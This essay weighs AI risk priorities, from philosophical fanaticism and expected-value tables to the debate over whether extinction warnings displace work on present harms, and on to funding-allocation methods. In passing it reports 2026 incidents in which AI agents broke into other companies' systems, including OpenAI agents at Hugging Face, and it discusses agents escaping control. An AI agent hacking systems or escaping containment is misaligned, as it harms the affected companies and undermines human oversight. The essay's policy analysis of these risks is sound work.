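Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can be better than a smaller benefit that is certain, without assuming that people should maximise expected value. The argument starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999 percent chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better. Cutting that chance by another millionth of its value seems better again if vastly more lives would be saved. After about 28 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion.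 If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from step to step, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

Wilkinson concedes that someone could stop the sequence by insisting that at some point no prize makes up for a slightly lower chance, but he thinks this leads to worse problems. One way to do it is to cap how much total value can count, so that each extra life counts for less as the total approaches the cap. Because the total includes past lives, whether to take a gamble today could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect.

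He also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, participants wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. The experiment is weak support, since misjudging a one-in-a-hundred chance doesn't show that people are wrong about a one-in-a-trillion chance.

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes ignoring very small probabilities. A common defence of maximising expected value is that it gives the best results over many repetitions, but one lifetime is too short for that to apply to very unlikely gambles. Someone who took a one-in-a-trillion gamble every day for 80 years would have about a 3 in 100 million chance of ever winning. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns the whole world, where so many people make choices that someone eventually wins even such gambles. That is true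 of independent gambles, but all attempts to save humanity's future depend on the same future, so there are not many separate outcomes to average over.

Monton's rule has its own problem when many people contribute to the same effort. If $1 billion lowers extinction risk by one in 100,000, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers it by one in ten billion. If all 100,000 donors ignored probabilities below one in a billion, none would give, even though together they would lower the risk by one in 100,000. That is ten times the risk of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride, which is one in a million. For this reason, Greaves and MacAskill think that fanaticism may be a problem for individuals but not for societies. Donors could avoid the problem by considering their combined effect, but they would then need a way to decide whose choices to include.

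Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of risky choices has at least one of three unpleasant features. It may be *reckless*, and recommend giving up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a huge one. It may be *timid*, and allow people to refuse an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Monton's rule is timid at its threshold. The proof doesn't show which of the three is least bad, so it cannot establish that fanaticism is correct.

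The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that people can stop using formal decision theory when values become huge, just as they managed without it for most of history. This is sensible advice for anyone tempted by a one-in-a-trillion gamble, but a funder still needs to know how large the values must be before setting the theory aside. Christian Tarsney thinks people who doubt fanaticism should prefer "permissivism", according to *Summary*, a forum post about one of his papers. On this view, neither the safe option nor the gamble has to be better. This avoids calling either choice irrational, but it gives no guidance in these cases.

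### What this means for probes and loss of control

The case for working on self-replicating probes now depends on nearly all of these premises. A strict person-affecting view gives such distant harm almost no weight. With a time preference of 1 percent a year, a death in 300 years counts for a twentieth of a death today. If the extinction risk is 20 percent a century, humanity has about an even chance of surviving those 300 years. The probes may also prove infeasible.

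Fanaticism is the view that a large enough payoff can outweigh any certain benefit, however unlikely the payoff is. It can override all these doubts, which is a reason to distrust it here. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that a settled Milky Way could support 10³⁶ human lives. Suppose spending $10 million on rules for probes had a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving that future. The spending would save 10²⁴ lives in expectation, compared with 2,500 if the same money bought bednets. Even if the chance were one in 10³⁰, the rules would save 400 times as many lives in expectation as the bednets. No evidence could distinguish these two probabilities, so nothing anyone learned about probes would change the decision.

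It isn't clear which rules on self-replicating probes would help. Although probes could ruin a galaxy, they are also the most likely means of settling one. By Bostrom's reasoning, a permanent ban could cause the loss that longtermists want to prevent, but a delay that made probes safer would do little harm.

For loss of control, by contrast, Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, gives reasons to pay for safety that don't depend on future generations. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that spending $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, with catastrophe taken here to mean extinction.

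| Use of $1 billion | Who counts | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁹ |
| AI safety | 10¹⁴ future people | 1 billion |
| AI safety | 10 billion people a century, with a constant 20% extinction risk | 500,000 |
| AI safety | The 8 billion people now alive | 80,000 |
| Bednets | People now alive | 250,000 |

If only people now alive count, AI safety saves fewer lives than bednets in the table. That result assumes a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, which Greaves and MacAskill chose to be very cautious. At 1 percent, with the same share of the risk removed, AI safety would save 800,000 people now alive, more than bednets would, so the case for it can hold without longtermism.

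The weight given to future people makes a much bigger difference to how long AI should be delayed for safety. Bostrom points out that someone who cares mainly about existing people also has a reason to hurry, because advanced technology might save them from dying of old age. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI would prevent all those deaths, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million people now alive, enough to justify a delay of about 16 months. If every potential future life counts, the same reduction justifies a delay of more than 10 million years.

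## Whether attention to long-range risks displaces work on present ones

If every potential future life counts, even a small chance of extinction outweighs almost any harm happening this year. Critics of long-range warnings fear that this ranking has spread from philosophy into newspapers, budgets and laws. They argue that warnings about extinction take up a large share of limited public attention, research money and legislators' time, so governments and companies do less about present harms than they otherwise would.

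The claim is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories about AI a month, 80 of them about present harms. Then a popular chatbot appears and they print 300, half about present harms and half about extinction. Coverage of present harms has nearly doubled, from 80 stories to 150, though its share has fallen from 80 to 50 percent. The extinction stories displaced coverage of present harms only if editors would otherwise have given some of that space to those harms rather than to unrelated news.

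### Recent versions of the claim

The most systematic argument that attention to long-range risks displaces work on present ones comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks deserve attention and that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. They think this stops happening once people rank risks by longtermist calculations, which always put extinction first and have no place for rights. They conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other".

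They are right about strong longtermism, at least if its premises hold. But many people worry about extinction for the sake of those now alive. Calculations on that basis, such as Jones's, can favour work on either long-range or present risks.

Loi and colleagues also argue that the long-term focus suits AI companies, because a distant superintelligence doesn't threaten anyone's profits today. This argument is less convincing, since a company that took the danger seriously would have to give up revenue. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to stop developing any model that reaches its "Critical" danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

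In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, and an Anthropic engineer, Evan Hubinger, put the chance at 10 percent or more within a decade. The science writer Philip Ball responded in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He believes both men were sincere. He wants urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright breaches and political deepfakes, and cites the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's view that talk of extinction may obscure such dangers even if nobody intends it to.

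Ball also complains that the language of doom shifts blame. News reports described OpenAI's agents as having "gone rogue" at Hugging Face, although OpenAI had turned off safeguards and left a route to the internet. This is a good objection to the reporting, but it is separate from the claim that long-range risks distract from present ones. Someone can hold OpenAI responsible for the break-in and still think a later break-in could be much worse.

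Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the mildest version of the claim in a November interview with Axios. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) reports that Mollick agrees people should worry about an apocalypse. He fears that panic about it will leave them unable to discuss anything else, including how policy could encourage employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

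*Big bang, low bar* makes the opposite complaint, that critics such as the editors of *Nature* want to push existential risk aside, or into the distant future, in favour of immediate risks. Both kinds of risk could get too little attention if product launches and promises of cures take most of it. Ball complains about those promises as much as about the warnings.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

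The best direct test of the claim concerns individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or their impact if they happened. Only the third experiment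 used all three ratings.

As intended, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows what happened to those ratings. The P-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

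| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Corrected P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
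| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, so if anything the headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold after correction for multiple tests but would have passed easily without it. The correction guards against reporting effects that don't exist, but Hoes and Gilardi are reporting the absence of an effect, which the correction makes easier to find.

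The third experiment is a better reason to discount the exception. It found a small rise in perceived impact, and a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely given its figures. But the two results differ by more than chance would normally produce. In the second experiment, half the participants were British, and each person rated one statement about immediate harms instead of all of them. Either difference might have affected the result.

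Participants in every group of the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms. The finding also does not seem to reflect the researchers' hopes. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticises Hoes for announcing the result with the dismissive phrase "sci-fi doom", and notes that any bias on her part would have favoured the distraction claim.

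The experiments are weaker evidence about governments and funders. A participant can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one cannot spend the same month on the other. Reading five headlines once is also very different from seeing years of coverage. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the result counts against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

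Public concern about AI may not influence politicians much anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in Gallup polls only about half a percent of people name AI, or advances in computing, as the most important issue. They suspect that most of these people have something local in mind, such as a new data centre. Many more people say they are concerned when pollsters ask about AI specifically. But so few voters put AI first that a politician who ignores it, whether the issue is bias or extinction, risks very little at the next election.

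### What politicians and companies did

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) tests the claim outside the laboratory. It identifies four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, it examines whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

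Investment in generative AI did rise, to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 level, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They argue similarly that executives were already powerful before anyone asked them about extinction. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline.

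The evidence on politicians is the most outdated. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. A year later California enacted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, so the veto no longer shows that legislators resist long-range concerns. SB 53 doesn't prove that these concerns displace work on present risks, though, because the deepfake laws came first.

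They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but allow that some trade-offs exist. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about superintelligence may think useless. They also cite evidence that searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations working on it held steady or grew. As with the newspaper stories, growth doesn't rule out displacement, because interest in AI of every kind was growing. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, and AlgorithmWatch works on present harms, so neither is a neutral judge.

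### Which risks institutions select

Another test is which risks institutions track. OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this change, and it looks like a clear case of a present harm losing its place on a list of tracked risks.

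OpenAI's reasons complicate that reading. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if people can identify a plausible route to severe harm, measure the relevant capability, and show that the harm is new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria and needed solutions across society, and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The same revision also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, which could kill many people, down to a research list, partly because studying them fully requires classified information.

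Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new danger level for harmful manipulation, meaning models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls this level exploratory and recommends only moderate security for such models, because manipulation causes damage more slowly and societies can defend themselves. In April 2026 Google also added lower warning levels for weapons and for AI that might undermine human control, to catch less extreme harm sooner, but none for manipulation.

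Both companies considered the same risk in the same year, so pressure from people worried about extinction can't by itself explain why one dropped it. They seem to have disagreed about whether persuasion could do enough damage. Either judgment is consistent with the persuasion experiments, which measure changes of opinion and not harm to a country.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name was meant to reflect the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would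 study criminal misuse with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

People who put bias first have reason to feel excluded by this. But the stated priorities, national security and crime, include two of the four present harms that Ball wants laws against. Long-range risk remained a concern, though a smaller one. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister said the country could not ignore the possibility of risks "from the models themselves".

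It is also unclear how much the institute's work changed. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was disappointed and saw a move from safety towards national security.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the broadest list of risks. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, including harm to democratic processes,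 according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Developers have some discretion over which of these other risks to include.

| Case | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | UK institute, 2025 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored persuasion | Removed | Exploratory level | Not among Kyle's examples | Always assessed, as manipulation |
| Chemical-weapon help | Tracked | Included | Included | Always assessed |
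| Industrial harm | Not listed | Not listed | Not among Kyle's examples | Not among the four named risks |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, self-replication under research | Included | Mentioned by ministers | Always assessed |
| Self-replicating probes | Not listed | Not listed | Not among Kyle's examples | Not among the four named risks |

None of these institutions names self-replicating probes. This suggests that longtermist calculations didn't determine their lists, since probes could affect more future lives than anything else on Earth. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties doesn't depend on future generations.

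Industrial harm is also missing from all four, although European law deals with part of it separately. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption, and the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report their energy use every year. These requirements don't limit energy use, and they don't apply to an oil company that uses AI to find more oil.

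So the lists leave out both the most distant case and the one with the best evidence of harm today. They favour sudden, severe damage that someone can trace to a particular model, whereas pollution like Southaven's is gradual and doesn't result from a model's capabilities. If attention to catastrophe displaces anything in these documents, it displaces slow harm, including accumulative risks.

### Money and staff

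Loi and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They don't give the period this covers, or a total for research on bias, privacy or working conditions. The figure shows that one funder spends heavily on safety research, but not that long-range work gets more money than work on present harms. It is also a poor measure of spending on long-range risks, because methods that make a superintelligence follow instructions might also stop a present-day AI agent from hacking into a company.

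Staff figures are no better. The organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges of advanced AI, but there is no obvious equivalent estimate for present harms. Producing one would mean deciding whether to count fraud investigators, content moderators and employment lawyers who deal with AI as part of a wider job.

Even complete accounts wouldn't show whether long-range work displaces present work, because donors don't divide a fixed budget for AI. A funder that chooses causes by expected harm might have spent the $336 million on preventing pandemics or on malaria bednets if it had never considered superintelligence. Displacement is more plausible within a budget already set aside for AI research. Loi and colleagues say, for example, that researchers can neglect emotional manipulation by chatbots when much of the money for alignment goes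 to existential risk. The $25.2 billion invested in generative AI is 75 times as large as Open Philanthropy's grants, so both kinds of safety work probably lose far more people to product development than to each other.

Influence may matter more than the totals. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues treat this as evidence of direct influence. The placement shows access, but they don't identify a bill on present harms that the Senate dropped or weakened because of it.

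### Whether extinction warnings help or hurt

In October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor put forward a version of the claim. They think that people who warn of extinction believe what they say, but that the warnings are wrong and counterproductive. In their account, the media give more coverage to the most frightening claim than to the best-supported one. The summer's break-ins by AI agents got a modest number of headlines, while Coxon's resignation and prediction of extinction got far more.

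They explain the difference without appealing to a conspiracy. Hacks are in the news every day, and these did no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction is frightening and easy to grasp, and many safety researchers were already anxious and eager to talk to journalists when Coxon resigned.

The obvious reply is that the warnings brought AI safety public attention that nothing else had. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it finally got the public's attention when Coxon resigned. The break-ins had already failed to hold that attention before he resigned, so his warning can't have taken coverage away from them.

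Attention to long-range risks may even have drawn attention to present ones. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could kill everyone, he pointed to the OpenAI break-in, according to Ball. Ball takes this as a sign of how weak the case for extinction is, and he may be right, but a prediction of extinction also led to a documented security failure being mentioned on television.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument about remedies. They object to treating every danger that AI amplifies as a problem to be solved inside the AI system. If a model makes it easier to plan a biological attack, a government worried mainly about rogue AI may pay for alignment research, when vaccines and disease monitoring would protect people whether or not the attackers use AI. The danger is real, but the money goes to the wrong remedy. Comparing what legislators proposed and funded before and after September 2026 might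 reveal this kind of mistake, which opinion surveys and counts of headlines can't detect.

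## How to divide effort when people disagree about the estimates

Funders and governments have to spend money before anyone settles how likely extinction is or how much future people matter. Several methods let them choose without agreeing on those estimates. Each method relies on some other judgement instead, and that judgement is usually its weakness.

### When work does the most good

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord starts from the fact that people see distant dangers poorly, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger came from another kind, or that ordinary researchers would have done the work anyway. Other things being equal, an hour of work on a risk is therefore worth more when the risk is close.

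Some work is worth more when it comes early. A change of direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and people benefit from training for longer if they get it early. An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that has to be done in stages also needs to start early, though Ord is unsure how early. He concludes that people should first choose a direction and build flexible resources, and leave most of the specific work until later. He thinks specific research done now could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early recruitment could have ten times as much.

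Persuasion, pollution and help with chemical weapons are close enough for specific work to make sense now. Ord used AI itself as his example of a distant risk. He expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. After the break-ins of 2026, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will help is no longer a good reason to put off research on controlling AI agents. It is still a good reason to put off work on self-replicating probes, which nobody can yet build.

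Ord's rule needs at least a rough date for each risk, and people disagree about dates too. People can also use the rule to justify recruiting forever. Ord partly guards against this by noting that growth levels off and that some early research is needed to find out whether a risk is credible.

### Keeping options open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), gives a reason to delay some decisions. A landowner who keeps a forest this year can still clear it next year, but she can't undo the clearing. If she will learn more about the forest's value in the meantime, she benefits from waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines this benefit as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

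The release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a similar decision, because nobody can recall them once people have made copies. Suppose a release would bring benefits of 10 units a year for two years. There is a 20 percent chance that the model will prove very useful to attackers, which would cause 70 units of harm in the second year. The developer has three choices:

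- release now: 20 − (0.2 × 70) = 6
- never release: 0
- test for a year, then release only if the model is safe: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Testing first is the best choice, even though it gives up a year of benefits. People don't have to agree on the 20 percent estimate to accept this. Testing first is better than immediate release whenever the probability of danger is above about 17 percent, so someone who puts it at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent should both want the test.

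Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the information itself never has negative value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk:

*E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])*

Here *A* and *B* are the uncertain values of two options and *E* is the average over the possibilities. Someone who chooses after learning the facts can take whichever option is better, while someone who chooses beforehand gets the same option whatever the facts turn out to be. But waiting may lose more value than the information adds. If a year of testing could not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, the developer in the example would do better to release the model immediately.

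Waiting can do permanent damage too. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only when the expected value of what people learn exceeds the losses from delay, including any permanent harm. People should act early where delay would make a harm irreversible, and put off their own irreversible steps where they can easily learn more first.

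| Case | What becomes permanent | What people can learn cheaply | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored persuasion | An election result | Whether a rule changes what campaigns do | Try rules that expire unless renewed |
| Chemical-weapon help | Deaths, and the release of weights | How much a model helps, from tests | Test before releasing weights |
| Industrial harm | Deaths and long-lasting emissions | Actual emissions, from monitors | Require proven equipment now, and measure before setting stricter limits |
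| Loss of control | An escape that nobody can end | How agents behave in contained tests | Build safeguards before wider use |
| Self-replicating probes | A launch | A great deal, since no launch is near | Wait, and avoid permanent treaties |

The weakness of this method is that people must judge in advance what they will learn and which harms are reversible. Someone who expects tests to miss the dangerous behaviour of advanced agents will see little value in a year of testing.

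Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply the same reasoning to AI law. They want governments to start setting up reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and the capacity to test models now, but to hold back restrictive rules until the need is clear. Institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty may have no time left to prepare. The plan is sensible, but one of their arguments for it goes too far. They claim that if AI may soon transform society, virtually anything that even slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth doing. That would also justify many of the strict rules they want to postpone. Even with a well-prepared agency in place, optimists and pessimists will probably still disagree about when to act.

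### Splitting a budget between outlooks

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains Open Philanthropy's rule of putting substantial resources behind every outlook it found highly plausible, rather than giving all its money to the cause that looked best. Karnofsky estimated that in a field such as AI risk, beyond a certain point, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten plausible outlooks, and a tenth of its money would do 5 units of good if spent on the best one and 1 unit if spent on any of the others. Putting all the money into the best one would only double the 5 units to 10, while an even split would achieve 5 + 9 = 14.

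This example divides 100 units of money among three outlooks according to invented confidence figures, using the same rate of diminishing returns. One unit of money does 1 unit of good, 10 units do 2 and 100 units do 4, but only if the outlook behind the spending is right.

| Outlook | Confidence | Money | Good done if right | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms first | 50% | 50 | 3.25 | 1.62 |
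| Catastrophe first, for people now alive | 30% | 30 | 2.78 | 0.84 |
| Far future first | 20% | 20 | 2.46 | 0.49 |

The split does 2.95 units of good in expectation. Giving everything to present harms, the favourite, does 4 × 0.5 = 2 units, and has an even chance of doing none. This result depends on diminishing returns. If every unit of money did the same amount of good, giving everything to the favourite would do more good than the split, by 50 to 38. For this reason Karnofsky doesn't recommend splitting to someone who gives $100,000 a year, which is too little to exhaust the best opportunities in any field.

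The first 50 units might go to persuasion and pollution, and the next 30 to chemical weapons and loss of control. Someone who puts the far future first would probably spend most of the last 20 on loss of control too, so probes would get very little.

The calculation assumes that a unit of good matters equally under every outlook. If the far-future outlook is right and its units matter more than eight times as much, putting all the effort into it does more good than this split. Longtermists claim the ratio is far larger than eight. Karnofsky accepts that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, but he thinks the plausible outlooks are roughly comparable in value.

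He also has an argument that doesn't require comparing them. People with different values, before knowing which of them will be rich, might agree that whoever gets the money will fund the others' causes too. At his rate of diminishing returns, the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have done for their own cause, and everyone else would gain a great deal.

Philosophers have proposed other rules for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe "my favourite theory", which tells people to act on the theory they find most likely. The result depends on how they count theories. If the present-harms outlook, at 50 percent, is split into one outlook about rights and one about welfare, at 25 percent each, the catastrophe outlook becomes the favourite at 30 percent even though nobody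 has changed their mind. Another rule weights each theory by how much is at stake under it, but this lets an unlikely theory with enormous stakes determine the decision, a problem similar to fanaticism.

Newberry and Ord prefer an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, then a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. A minority therefore always has some chance of winning, which gives the majority a reason to compromise. But Newberry and Ord leave some of the procedure open, so two people with identical beliefs could imagine different bargains.

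*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) points out that splitting money in proportion to confidence also fails in some situations. It cannot settle a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to pass a law. It can also waste money when two outlooks support opposite goals. For example, a donor gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, and the effects cancel out. She could have bought malaria nets, which have some value under both of her moral theories. A funder who paid for one campaign for open model weights and another against them would make the same mistake. Kaczmarek and colleagues favour bargaining between the outlooks over spending each one's share separately.

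### Choosing the smallest worst regret

Another method uses outcomes but no probabilities. A measure's regret in each possible future is how much worse it does than the best available measure in that future. The rule is to choose the measure whose largest regret is smallest. The scores in this table are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

| Measure | AI stays much as it is | AI helps many attackers | Agents can escape control | Largest regret |
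|---|---|---|---|---|
| License powerful models and ban open weights | −20 (50) | 30 (20) | 60 (0) | 50 |
| Strengthen defences, reporting and audits | 20 (10) | 50 (0) | 35 (25) | 25 |
| Encourage open release and competition | 30 (0) | 10 (40) | −40 (100) | 100 |

Persuasion and industrial harm matter most in the first future, chemical weapons in the second, and loss of control in the third. Stronger defences rank first overall, although they are the best measure in only one of the three futures. Adding a column for self-replicating probes would not change this result, because none of these measures affects them.

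People can use the table without agreeing on how likely each future is, but they still need to agree on how bad it would be. If all the scores for an escape were ten times as large, the regret for strengthening defences would rise to 250, and licensing would have the lowest regret, at 50. More than doubling the scores is enough to change the result. Someone who thinks of an escape as a costly internet failure will therefore choose different measures from someone who thinks of it as extinction.

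The winning measure resembles what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience, the capacity of a society to deal with harm. They made the case for it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that shares its name with their newsletter. They consider three groups of policies "no regret", because these would help however AI develops:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
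- building knowledge and expertise, for example through research on risks and transparency rules
- preparing for specific dangers with early warnings, incident reports and better defences

A fourth group of policies, which includes open model releases, would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these policies cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Changing course is hard with open weights, since a government cannot take back a model people have already downloaded. Their advice makes more sense for policies that a legislature can undo, such as several competing regulators.

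Some researchers prefer resilience to "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. The techniques for building models are widely known, and a policy that relies only on restricting access fails if someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. Their 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, so restrictions delay wider access only briefly. Governments should use that delay to screen orders for synthetic biology, track dangerous materials, and test the defences of hospitals and power grids.

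This argument works well for chemical weapons, which still require materials and equipment. It is much weaker for an irreversible loss of control, because resilience requires a society that survives to recover. Resilience also requires legislatures, agencies and companies to work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is not known for doing this well. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, notes that their case against heavy restrictions does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and environmental damage, so a rule on turbine exhaust, for example, has to be judged on its own evidence.

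### Measures that need no shared reasons

*AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is not normal, Western countries can't safely slow down their defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps cooperate on the basis of this kind of agreement, which they called an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for people supporting the same measure without agreeing on why.

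Sætra and Danaher suggest that the camps borrow from ordinary risk management. A company responds to each risk in proportion to its level and makes sure the responses fit together. It can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. With AI, everyone could tolerate the risk from space probes for now. The other responses could include treating turbine exhaust with catalytic equipment, screening a chatbot's answers about chemical weapons, insuring against losses from personalised fraud, and ending any test in which agents leave their assigned network.

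Some critics would refuse to take part because they see the choice of which risks to assess as political. Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Sætra and Danaher think such critics might accept a temporary truce on a few measures, and cite Stix and Maas's examples of algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI. Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, is more optimistic and wants governments to address both kinds of risk through bodies such as the United Nations, but she doesn't explain how they should divide limited money and staff. Measures that serve both camps make that division easier.

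Incident reporting is probably the best candidate. The same system could collect cases of AI fraud and cases of agents breaking into other companies' computers. Existing databases rely heavily on news stories, so they miss incidents that journalists don't notice or don't find interesting. A legal duty to report may have gaps too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European duty has key limitations, and recommends that regulators interpret it according to its purpose so that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are reported.

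The camps could still disagree about what counts as an incident, but that is a much smaller dispute than whether extinction is plausible. People worried about catastrophe want reports of near misses inside a laboratory, even if nobody was hurt, while those worried about discrimination want reports of harmful decisions by systems that worked as designed. A law can require both, which would mean more paperwork.

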